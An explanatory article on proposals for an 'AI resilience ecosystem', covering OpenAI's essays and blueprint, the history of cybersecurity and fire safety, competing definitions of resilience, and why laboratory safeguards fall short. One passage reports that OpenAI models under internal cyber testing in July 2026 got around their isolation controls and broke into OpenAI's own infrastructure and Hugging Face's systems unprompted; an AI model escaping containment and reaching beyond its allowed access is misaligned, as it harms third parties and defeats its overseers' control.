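# The AI resilience ecosystem: proposals for protecting society beyond the safety measures of individual laboratories

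## What the proposal says and what it is modelled on

An AI resilience ecosystem is a proposed set of institutions, tools and routines across society that would keep the harm from AI tolerable even when the companies that make AI fail to prevent it. OpenAI used the phrase on 6 November 2025. Researchers had already worked on similar ideas under the names "adaptation" and "societal resilience".

The case for such an ecosystem begins with the limits of what one developer can do. A developer can build *safeguards* into or around its own model, such as refusals of dangerous requests, monitoring, and access limits, but these have no effect on a competitor's model. They also become much less effective once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or "weights", because anyone with the hardware can then run this *open-weight model* and remove the safeguards. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*,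 OpenAI expects that attackers may be able to misuse any *frontier model* in the industry, meaning any of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### The text of November 2025

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) is a short essay with five recommendations. Frontier laboratories should agree on shared safety principles and tell one another about new risks. Public oversight should be in proportion to AI's capabilities. Society should build a resilience ecosystem. Laboratories and governments should keep measuring and reporting what AI does to the world. Adults should be able to use AI on their own terms, within broad bounds that society defines. OpenAI went further on shared standards in a late 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that no developer pass certain capability thresholds without demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

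The essay describes two schools of thought about AI. One holds that AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, and that society will have time to adjust with the usual policy tools. The other holds that superintelligence will arrive and spread at unprecedented speed, in which case OpenAI doubts that typical regulation could do much. OpenAI calls the resilience ecosystem essential in either case.

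In its four-sentence passage on resilience, OpenAI writes that when the internet emerged, "we didn't protect it with a single policy or company". Instead, a field grew up that included software, encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams. It reduced the risk, without eliminating it, to a level people could live with, so they trusted digital infrastructure enough to build their lives and economies on it. OpenAI argues that AI will need something analogous and that national governments should encourage it through industrial policy.

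The measure of success is tolerable risk plus public trust, a much lower bar than preventing every serious harm. OpenAI gives government the role of promoting the ecosystem and mentions no obligation on anyone to build or join it. A few paragraphs earlier, it argues that most developers and almost all uses of the AI of late 2025 should face minimal additional regulation. OpenAI also does not specify in this passage what the AI counterpart of an encryption protocol or an emergency response team would be.

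### The Foundation's programme and the federal blueprint

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, left frontier research in March 2026 to run resilience work at the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*). *Resilience in the age of AI*, which he published on 1 June, explains the change of view behind the programme. The early OpenAI team thought that a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, the technical problem of making a model behave as people intend. Zaremba now calls alignment one part of the puzzle. The Foundation plans to spend a combined total of billions of dollars on resilience and medical research.

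The programme starts with four areas. In biology, the OpenAI Foundation favours defences that work against any pathogen, since nobody can know which one an attacker would choose. These defences are tighter control of materials and equipment, earlier detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and medical countermeasures. In cybersecurity, the Foundation wants to help organisations that cannot afford to spend what large companies do. Model safety covers independent institutions to evaluate models, and public infrastructure to verify that developers deploy them safely. The fourth area is AI's effect on young people, where the Foundation will pay for research first and expects standards to follow. It had named all of these areas except cybersecurity in an earlier outline. A separate programme handles AI's effects on jobs, which are part of the same agenda.

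OpenAI then included resilience in a proposal for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal is dated 2 June, and OpenAI announced it the next day in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The first two parts cover a national safety law and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests frontier models, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does in Britain. Part 3 starts from the premise that no evaluation process or single organisation can eliminate every risk, and it lists five measures. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the blueprint provision by provision, and her commentary is the most useful independent check on it.

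OpenAI first asks for legal certainty so that competing laboratories can share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reads this as a request for protection from antitrust law. She notes that cybersecurity offers a narrow precedent, which typically covers "indicators of compromise", factual and short-lived data about particular attacks. Sharing evaluation methods and lessons that bear on the release of a model comes much closer to competitors coordinating how their industry operates.

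The second measure is to protect America's lead in computing power through export controls and investment. Khan observes that this mostly endorses a policy already under way, and it has little to do with the distributed protection described in the November essay. The third measure would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not passed a recognised safety evaluation. Khan considers it one of the more enforceable measures because the government controls its own purchasing, though no such evaluation exists yet.

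The demand that defensive capabilities "scale faster than offensive capabilities" is closest to the original idea. OpenAI wants public investment in AI-enabled biodefence, cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure, and rapid response, all of which would limit the damage from misuse, whatever its source. For examples, it cites its own cyber plan, which OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* summarises under five headings, beginning with wider access to defensive tools. Khan does not object to the investments, which existing agencies could deliver, but she argues that the goal has no metric, so no official could manage it or verify that it had been met. She adds that offence may move faster than defence in parts of biology.

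The last measure directs federal agencies to study the feasibility and cost of ideas that OpenAI had floated in April. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists nine of them under the heading of a resilient society, including some of the counterparts that the November essay lacked. Incident reporting systems would correspond to the monitoring of networks. "Model containment playbooks", coordinated plans to limit the harm from a dangerous or uncontrolled system, would correspond to emergency response. A "trust stack" for verifying what an AI system produced or did would serve some of the functions of encryption and digital certificates. OpenAI called these ideas early and exploratory, and *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) treated the document behind the list as advertising. Two months later, the blueprint still proposed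 only to study the feasibility of the containment playbooks and the trust infrastructure. Cyber defence has advanced furthest since then. On 21 October 2026, OpenAI published a second blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, on that subject alone.

Others proposed similar ideas before OpenAI. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for "defensive accelerationism", which means deliberately speeding up technologies that favour defence. In 2024 Jamie Bernardi and colleagues published *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an academic framework for reducing harm from AI capabilities that have already spread. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of some thirty governments, treated societal resilience as a separate subject. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Institutions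 Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience* takes a broader, more personal view of resilience. It is part of a collection in which hundreds of experts answered a question about the capacities people need to cope with AI.

### How the field of cybersecurity grew

OpenAI uses the history of cybersecurity as its main evidence but does not document that history. The historical record supports the claim that no single company or policy was responsible for improving cybersecurity, though it also shows that progress was slow.

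On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself between computers through weak passwords and flaws in common Unix software. A misjudgement in the copying routine made it infect the same machines repeatedly until they were too slow to use. The usual rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analysed the worm and had fixes within a day or so, but many sites had disconnected to protect themselves and could not receive them. Nobody was responsible for coordinating the response. Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the first computer emergency response team, the CERT Coordination Center. After another worm struck NASA's network in October 1989 and showed that the new teams communicated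 badly with one another, they founded an international forum, FIRST, in 1990 to improve communication.

A shared list of vulnerabilities took another nine years. Until then, each maker of security software used its own names for flaws, so an administrator with two products could not easily tell whether two warnings referred to the same flaw. In September 1999 MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list with 321 entries. Each flaw on the list has one public identifier, which is used in scanners, patches and alerts. The list still depends on a federal contract, which came within a day of lapsing in April 2025.

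The information-sharing centres grew out of a 1997 report by a presidential commission, which warned that power, banking and telecommunications had come to depend on vulnerable networks. In May 1998 President Clinton issued a directive that encouraged each sector to set up a centre where competitors could pool reports of attacks, and the financial sector opened the first in 1999. Web encryption took longer to become common. Netscape released its protocol for encrypted web pages in 1995, but the share of pages that Firefox users loaded encrypted did not reach half until early 2017. By then a free certificate service had removed the cost, and browser makers had begun to mark some unencrypted pages as insecure.

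Almost none of this was compulsory for the first fifteen years. DARPA provided funding, and Clinton's directive encouraged voluntary action. Obligations came later and piecemeal. A California law in force from 2003 required companies to tell people when their personal data leaked, and the other states eventually copied it. The payment card companies imposed security rules on shops from 2004. Congress did not pass a law creating a general duty to report serious cyber incidents in critical infrastructure until 2022, thirty-four years after the Morris worm. Khan points out that four years later there is still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

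People disagree about whether the result is a level of risk that society can live with. Most people bank and shop online. But Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an October 2026 opinion piece by two law students, reports that a single criminal gang had locked up the systems of at least 600 businesses and infrastructure operators. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has warned organisations more than 4,300 times since late 2022 that someone was hacking them. The piece argues that a victim who needs the best AI models for defence during an attack has no dependable number to call.

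### Fire and electricity

The November essay modelled agreements between laboratories on building codes and fire standards. Zaremba models the whole ecosystem on how society protects itself against the dangers of fire and electricity, and he describes both as having layers of protection. For fire, these are fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and codes. For electricity, they are insulation, circuit breakers, testing bodies and codes.

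His account leaves out most of the disasters and most of the coercion. After the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament required Londoners to rebuild in brick or stone. When central Baltimore burned in 1904, fire engines arrived from other cities with hoses that did not fit the local hydrants. The National Fire Protection Association adopted a standard coupling the following year, but cities were free to ignore it, and a century later most of the largest American cities still had not fully converted. The Triangle factory fire of 1911 killed 146 garment workers in New York, many of them behind a locked door. The state then passed a series of laws on exits, alarms and sprinklers.

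Electrical safety developed faster, largely because insurers were losing money. Edison's Pearl Street power station began supplying Manhattan in 1882. In 1894 William Merrill, an engineer insurers had sent to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, opened the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. The first National Electrical Code followed in 1897, fifteen years after the first power station, but it was only a model text. It bound builders when a city or state wrote it into law, or when an insurer refused to cover buildings that broke it. Later editions added safety devices as engineers invented them. The ground-fault interrupter, which cuts the current before a shock can kill, dates from the 1960s, and the code required it in more rooms over the following decades.

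In both cases, somebody with power over property owners made good practice a condition of doing business. OpenAI's resilience passage has no equivalent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, argues that compulsion can instead make systems more fragile. It says American regulators created brittleness by keeping communications, airspace and electricity artificially apart, with single points of failure such as the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. Colonial is an awkward example, because federal cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines were voluntary and the government introduced binding rules only after criminals attacked the company's computers in May 2021.

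### Where the comparison with AI strains

Zaremba himself says speed is the critical difference, because fire safety had millennia to develop and electrical safety had decades, while AI safety has only years. The time pressure was already visible in 2026, when AI models, including OpenAI's, helped find severe flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece by a cybersecurity researcher at Vanderbilt University, the finders told PHP's maintainers privately in August, and the maintainers spent two months on a fix before releasing it in October. Amazon saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before publication, and within days attackers were using them in four countries. The cybersecurity ecosystem was working roughly as designed. The researcher argues that monthly patches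 and quiet disclosure are safe only while few people can find such flaws, and he expects open-weight models, which he puts only months behind the frontier, to end that.

His forecast may prove too gloomy, since defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reported that more than 100 companies had made a similar appeal in late August. But AI speeds up some parts of the ecosystem more than others. A model can write a patch in minutes, while a water utility with two technicians still has to install it, and a legislature needs years to agree on what counts as an incident.

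The second strain on the analogy is that AI systems act. "There is no way to align fire," Zaremba told Heath, who took the word resilience to imply that AI's advance is inevitable and something to withstand. But a company trains each AI model, chooses when to release it and can at least partly shape what it does, so comparing AI to fire understates the company's responsibility. The comparison also makes the hazard look simpler than it is, because AI systems can look for ways around a defence and fire cannot. Even the Morris worm had a fixed set of tricks, and administrators who closed the holes it used were safe from it. In July 2026 OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards, and the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They went on to compromise parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts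 AI models. OpenAI says that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

Finally, cybersecurity relies on repair. After a vendor ships an update or an administrator restores a backup, the machine usually works as well as before. Many of the harms that worry the Foundation can't be repaired this way. An engineered pathogen can't be recalled once it is spreading, and a teenager can't get back years in which a chatbot replaced friends, if research finds that this is happening. Updates can fail even within computing, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies. Fire safety is a closer precedent for such harms. Fire codes assume that some fires will start and that what burns is gone, so many of their requirements concern exits, walls and alarms that must be in place beforehand.

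## What resilience to AI means

OpenAI's November 2025 essay calls for resilience without defining it. The researchers who do define the word disagree about what it covers. A chip export control or a better-behaved model makes society more resilient under some definitions but not others.

AI researchers borrowed the term "resilience" from other fields. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) traces it to ecology, where C. S. Holling used it in 1973 for a system's ability to absorb change and keep the relationships between its parts despite repeated unexpected events. Social scientists later applied it to communities, which can also learn from a disruption and rebuild their institutions before the next one. The paper stresses that resilience is always to a particular kind of disruption. For example, a country with excellent hospitals and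 poor network security may cope well with an epidemic but badly with a cyberattack.

### The definitions in use

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines *adaptation* as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. This means changing something around the model, such as a law, a habit or the way a bank checks who is calling. The paper calls for more adaptation because controls on the models themselves become harder to maintain as more developers can build them. It uses *resilience* to mean the capacity to keep adapting. A bank that has trained its staff to spot this year's fraudulent emails has adapted, but it is resilient only if it will also notice and respond to next year's trick.

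The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms from AI. In cybersecurity, a second login step helps an organisation resist an attack. Dividing its network into sections helps it absorb one, since staff can isolate the infected part while the rest keeps working. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom, and reporting the incident to a qualified body helps it and others adapt. The same four functions apply to slower harms such as job losses, for which Bengio and colleagues suggest early warnings about occupations at risk, unemployment insurance, retraining and lifelong learning. They acknowledge that one measure can serve several functions.

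Their glossary gives a shorter definition that includes "absorb", "adapt" and "recover" but omits "resist". The omission may be accidental, but it limits resilience to what societies do once a shock arrives, which excludes prevention. Audits that flag a model's risks before release, which Bengio and colleagues list as a resistance measure, would no longer count as resilience.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) reports another way of dividing resilience, drawn from the wider literature. *Coping capacity* is the short-term ability to respond to a disruption, absorb it and recover. *Adaptive capacity* is the longer-term ability to plan for future challenges and adjust to them. *Transformative capacity* is the ability to put the whole system on a new and better path, which can mean changing its institutions fundamentally. Gandhi and colleagues include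 transformative capacity in adaptive capacity for their own indicators, which they tried out on Australia.

They also point to a tension, missing from the shorter definitions, between coping, which preserves a system, and adaptation and transformation, which change it. Suppose fraudsters learn to clone customers' voices. A bank that copes well restores its voice-recognition logins within hours, whereas a bank that adapts well stops treating a voice as proof of identity. The bank that copes best may be the slowest to change, because its quick recoveries make change seem unnecessary.

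### The causal chain

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five events. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses a message tailored to one person to trick them into giving up access or information.

1. Development: a company builds a model that can write convincing messages.
2. Diffusion: the model becomes available to many users.
3. Use: a criminal uses it to send spear-phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer.
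4. Initial harm: an employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into sensitive files.
5. Impact: the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and more people die as a result.

Society can intervene before each of these events. Before development or diffusion, it can influence what the model does or who has it. A developer might train the model to refuse certain requests, offer it only through a service the developer can monitor, or cut off customers who break the terms. Bernardi and colleagues call these *capability-modifying interventions*. Adaptation covers interventions later in the chain.

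*Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or less attractive before it happens. A company can make its employees' names and contact details hard to find, so that the criminal has fewer people to write to. A credible threat of prosecution also counts as avoidance because it discourages people beforehand, even though the punishment comes after the crime.

*Defence* is meant to stop an attempted attack from succeeding. The manufacturer can train its staff to recognise phishing and can install software that warns them about suspect emails. It can also restrict the most sensitive files to a few employees, who need a colleague's approval to open them.

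*Remedy* limits the harm once the break-in has happened. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones. Documents alone are often not enough to build a weapon, so a government might make it less attractive for engineers with the relevant know-how to work for the foreign state. For AI-generated election propaganda, Bernardi and colleagues suggest rerunning the election as a last resort, which has precedents in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia. A remedy can leave people better off than before, for instance if compensation for a lost job exceeds the old salary.

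The boundaries between stages depend partly on the analyst's choices. Bernardi and colleagues advise analysts to fix one event of interest and arrange the others around it. The planted documents are a remedy if the initial harm is the break-in, but a defence if it is the copied weapon, so the harm has to be specified before either label is clear.

The chain also applies when nobody intends harm. Institutions may rely on AI for more and more decisions because it seems cheaper or better. The initial harm occurs when people can no longer oversee important decisions effectively, and the impact is the damage that bad decisions cause.

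The categories of the different frameworks do not line up, although all of them use some form of the word "adapt":

| Measure | Bernardi and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Gandhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Avoidance | Resist | Adaptive capacity |
| Stockpiles of medicines and vaccines | Remedy | Recover | Coping capacity |
| Public education about AI | Defence | Resist | Adaptive capacity |
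| Incident reporting | Remedy | Adapt | Coping capacity |

Bernardi and colleagues do not classify the two biological measures, but their definitions imply the same classification as the table. Incident reporting is the clearest example of the problem. Gandhi and colleagues count tracking cyber incidents as part of coping with the present emergency, while Bengio and colleagues value reports as a way to learn about the next one. Reports can serve both purposes, so a government that wants to strengthen "adaptation" still has to decide which one to fund.

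### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe resilience as society's ability to keep repeating a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results.

Assessing a risk means describing a specific path from an AI capability to a harm and gathering evidence about it. Records of large training runs give some indication of what is coming. Tests before release show what a model can do, usage statistics show where people have begun to rely on it, and incident reports show where it has already gone wrong. Early information gives people more time to prepare. DARPA and ARPA-H, the American research agencies for defence and health, expected that AI able to find software flaws would spread, and they invested in hardening infrastructure before it did. The risks of AI are harder to assess than those of smoking were, because AI often contributes to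 harm indirectly.

Researchers then look for points where avoidance, defence or remedy could interrupt the path. They have to compare the options by cost, effect and how much useful activity each would obstruct. Evidence can come from models, controlled trials or natural experiments. Sometimes the right response does not exist yet and somebody has to invent it, as engineers invented the airbag.

Finally, institutions have to carry out the chosen measures, find out whether they work, and expand, change or drop them accordingly. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to fail where people do not share an understanding of the problem, where institutions lack money or skill, or where countries do not coordinate. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. For AI, measurement may be the weakest part of the cycle. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence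 on whether most resilience measures work against harms from AI, so a society could repeat the cycle several times without learning much.

The cycle also has to keep up with the technology. If a country takes four years to complete it, its new defences will be designed for models that attackers have already replaced. Some harms also happen too quickly to allow a second attempt. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a sudden disruption of the labour market, which could cause instability that is much harder to deal with than the early stages of automation would have been.

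### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the layers combine. Suppose criminals make 1,000 AI-assisted attacks a year on a country's companies, 2% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected annual loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $200 million.

Now suppose that avoidance prevents 30% of the attempts, defence halves the success rate, and remedy cuts the cost of each success by 40%. The share of the loss that remains is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21, so the country loses $42 million. None of these layers is impressive alone, and even the best of them would leave a loss of $100 million. In general, for *N* attempts with success rate *p* and cost *c*, and for reductions *a* from avoidance, *d* from defence and *r* from remedy, the expected loss is

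*N*(1 − *a*) × *p*(1 − *d*) × *c*(1 − *r*).

Better and cheaper AI then lets criminals make five times as many attempts:

| Situation | Attempts that go ahead | Successes | Cost of each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1,000 | 20 | $10 million | $200 million |
| All three layers | 700 | 7 | $6 million | $42 million |
| Same layers, five times the attempts | 3,500 | 35 | $6 million | $210 million |
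| Same, with defence raised to 90% | 3,500 | 7 | $6 million | $42 million |

Protection has to improve as AI capability grows to keep losses from rising. With its protection unchanged, the country is now slightly worse off than it would have been with no protection at the old volume of attacks. To bring losses back to $42 million by defence alone, it has to stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, up from 50%. If the new models also double the underlying success rate to 4%, the country loses $420 million with its original layers of protection.

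The multiplication also assumes that the layers work independently. Suppose the 300 attempts that avoidance prevents all come from amateurs who would have failed anyway. The skilled attackers would still succeed 20 times without defence. Defence halves that to 10, and at $6 million each the loss is $60 million. Or suppose the companies with the weakest defences are also the ones without backups, so remedy does nothing where attackers get in. The seven successes then cost $10 million each, or $70 million. If both are true, the loss is $100 million, more than twice the estimate.

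The formula still gives the right answer if each percentage describes the attacks that reach that layer. Bernardi and colleagues set up their stages this way, holding the use fixed when they consider defence and the initial harm fixed when they consider remedy. The errors come from measuring each layer separately, using average attackers and average companies, and multiplying the results.

Layers can also depend on the same thing without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work. Similarly, an email filter and a recovery plan that rely on the same AI provider could fail at the same time. An average cost of $42 million a year can hide such a risk, because most of the cost would fall in one ruinous year.

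### Hard cases

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm from AI without changing AI systems or their availability. Resilience proposals include several measures that meet this definition and several that do not.

DNA synthesis screening is a form of adaptation. Companies that make custom DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. This leaves AI models unchanged but makes it harder to use their advice to produce a pathogen. Screening counts as avoidance because it denies an attacker a necessary resource. An analyst who considers the chatbot request to be the harmful use would call screening defence, because it happens after that request.

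The ban on unevaluated frontier models in federal agencies, which OpenAI proposed in its blueprint, counts as resilience less clearly. The models remain on sale to everyone else, and the government changes only its own behaviour as a customer, though one could object that limiting who has a model is a control on diffusion. Bernardi and colleagues classify a similar rule as avoidance. It would keep AI out of certain government roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. However, the ban protects people only from failures of the government's own AI, not from a criminal who uses the same unevaluated model.

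Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access gradually, fails the test. Bernardi and colleagues class it as a diffusion intervention, but they still recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. This is consistent, since society can use the extra time to become more resilient, but the delay does not itself make it so.

Export controls on chips do not count as resilience for the same reason, since they aim to limit who can develop and run the most capable models. OpenAI's blueprint nevertheless includes them in its resilience strategy and describes leadership in computing as a safety strategy in its own right. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts investment in AI resilience and chip controls under separate headings. The purpose it gives for the controls is to extend the American lead and so gain time and leverage.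 The same item in OpenAI's blueprint also proposes a strategic reserve of computing capacity, which comes closer to adaptation because a government could use it to run defensive systems.

Alignment research is the hardest to classify. Zaremba lists stronger human control over AI models as one of the four areas of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme. Alignment changes the model, so by definition it is not adaptation, and Bernardi and colleagues place training a model to refuse harmful requests at the development stage. But in their example about reliance on AI decision-makers, they classify efforts to make AI act as humans wish as defence. They seem to reason that institutions in this example already rely on AI, and that better-behaved AI would stop that reliance from doing harm.

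The definition is the better guide here. One developer's alignment work, like other safeguards, does nothing about a competitor's model or an altered open-weight one, and adaptation is meant for those situations. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also distinguishes resilience from both solving alignment and slowing development. Its account of resilience includes being able to withstand the shutdown of critical infrastructure if that is the only way to contain an AI system. The paper calls such measures highly tractable but concedes that the public cannot tell whether existing plans would work in a nationwide shutdown.

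Independent testing of models falls on neither side of this distinction, because test results change nothing by themselves. They inform the first step of the adaptation cycle, so they add to resilience as Bernardi and colleagues define it, whether a developer uses them to fix its model or a hospital uses them to choose a product.

### When the word covers everything

Alignment and export controls are still worthwhile, and a government may reasonably include them in the same strategy as backups and stockpiles. It becomes a problem if the government counts them all as resilience and stops checking which kinds of protection it has. A country with well-aligned models, strict chip controls and careful staged releases would look resilient on a broad definition, even if its hospitals had no working backups. If someone abroad then published a capable open-weight model without safeguards, all three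 protections could fail at once, leaving the country without a fallback.

Funding also becomes hard to track. Bengio and colleagues report that the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions to AI resilience. If "resilience" can mean either alignment research or network security for a small hospital, nobody can tell from this figure how much protection the hospital will get.

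A broad word can also leave unclear which harms it covers. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint confines "safety" to catastrophic risks, such as weapons and loss of control, and omits fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. Bengio and colleagues include synthetic media, crime and the labour market in their account of resilience. Two governments could therefore both promise resilience to AI while preparing for almost entirely different events.

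Simons and colleagues warn that "societal resilience" could become an empty buzzword, and note that technology companies already use it to promote their philanthropy and to support positions against regulation. They also raise the objection that such talk makes the technology seem inevitable and passes responsibility to people downstream, who must then adjust. A narrow definition of resilience does not answer this objection and may even strengthen it, since adaptation by definition leaves the AI unchanged and means that everyone else has to change. But a narrow definition does make clear which work belongs to developers and which to everyone else. A developer that decides when to release a model also decides how long a school or a water utility has to prepare. If the release decision and the preparation are both called resilience, it is harder to establish afterwards who failed to do their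 part.

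## Why safeguards inside the laboratories are not enough

Few advocates of resilience object to safeguards. They object to relying on them, and their argument has five premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities spread to developers who apply weaker safeguards or none.
2. Safeguards sometimes fail even at careful developers.
3. Some harms arise from interactions that no developer sees.
4. Restricting a capability also restricts its good uses.
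5. Society can build protection in time.

The first four explain why society needs protection beyond what developers build into their models. Only the fifth implies that resilience would work, and it is the hardest to establish.

### Dangerous capabilities spread

Training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that cost, and by 2024 about 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government that wanted to supervise everyone able to build such a model might eventually have to monitor private citizens.

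Some of these developers choose weak safeguards. The French company Mistral has released models without any, leaving moderation to users. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reported that safeguards had barely hindered its hacking tests on recent open-weight models. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from the American developer Anthropic. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and $1.19 with V4-Pro from DeepSeek, both Chinese developers.

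The most dangerous capabilities had not yet spread that summer. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. They gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. One could conclude that the models that most need safeguards have them.

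That conclusion holds only for a while. Kimi K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before. Its safeguards did not stop it. The network was an easy, undefended target, but many small organisations are not much better protected.

### What developers miss or cannot see

Even careful developers' safeguards sometimes fail, as OpenAI's did when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They still have some value. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that model safeguards are inherently brittle against misuse but grants that they hinder casual attackers.

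Their deeper objection is that a model often lacks the information it needs to recognise misuse. A criminal running a spear-phishing campaign might use AI to scan social media profiles, pick out employees who reveal a lot about themselves, write to each of them, and use the passwords they give away. Most of these steps look innocent on their own. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a criminal, because only the attacker's software connects the steps.

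A developer can keep records of each customer's requests and connect the steps of an attack made through one account, but an attacker can avoid this by dividing the work among several providers or running an open-weight model privately for the suspicious parts. Developers could also give their models more information about users, such as their browsing history, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this breaks the basic security rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires. The collected data could itself be stolen.

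Other harms have no attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen working conditions, increase inequality and erode trust because many people and organisations will use it to advance their own interests. Each product involved might pass every safety test. They compare this with social media, where competition from TikTok pushed rival companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and where researchers still disagree about how much harm resulted. But if nobody can trace a harm to its causes, it is also hard to know which protection to build, which is a reason to doubt resilience measures as well as laboratory safeguards.

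### Restrictions cost defenders too

Safeguards also face what Bernardi and colleagues call the use-misuse trade-off. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who develop treatments. In cybersecurity, legitimate use and misuse overlap almost completely, because people look for flaws in much the same way whether they want to fix or exploit them.

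Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows how much defenders can gain from AI. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model from Anthropic, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

However, Mozilla got its model through selective access, so its success is also the best evidence against the premise. If developers can restrict a capability to vetted defenders, they can keep much of the benefit, though how much depends on whom they vet. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face defended itself during the July breach partly with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. A critic quoted in the article doubts that such successes will spread, because a hospital can't change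 its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

The premise is therefore a strong argument against blanket refusal but a weaker one against trusted access. Whether defenders outside the vetted group can act quickly enough depends on the last premise.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) how society could protect itself in time. She agrees that AI may help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions, but disagrees that governments must therefore keep models with these capabilities out of circulation indefinitely.

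Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* covers the most capable systems at a given time. These take enormous computing clusters to train, so governments can find and watch them. A *fixed-capability target* is a specific level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but later ones cost less and less. Toner says that a task can go from needing a world-class cluster to running on a good gaming chip in a couple of years.

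She illustrates the difficulty by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would similarly become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Toner proposes instead to use the time before a capability spreads. During this *adaptation buffer*, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might teach infrastructure operators about the coming attacks, build the newest models into defensive software or plan for recovery. Toner stresses that many useful measures do not require AI.

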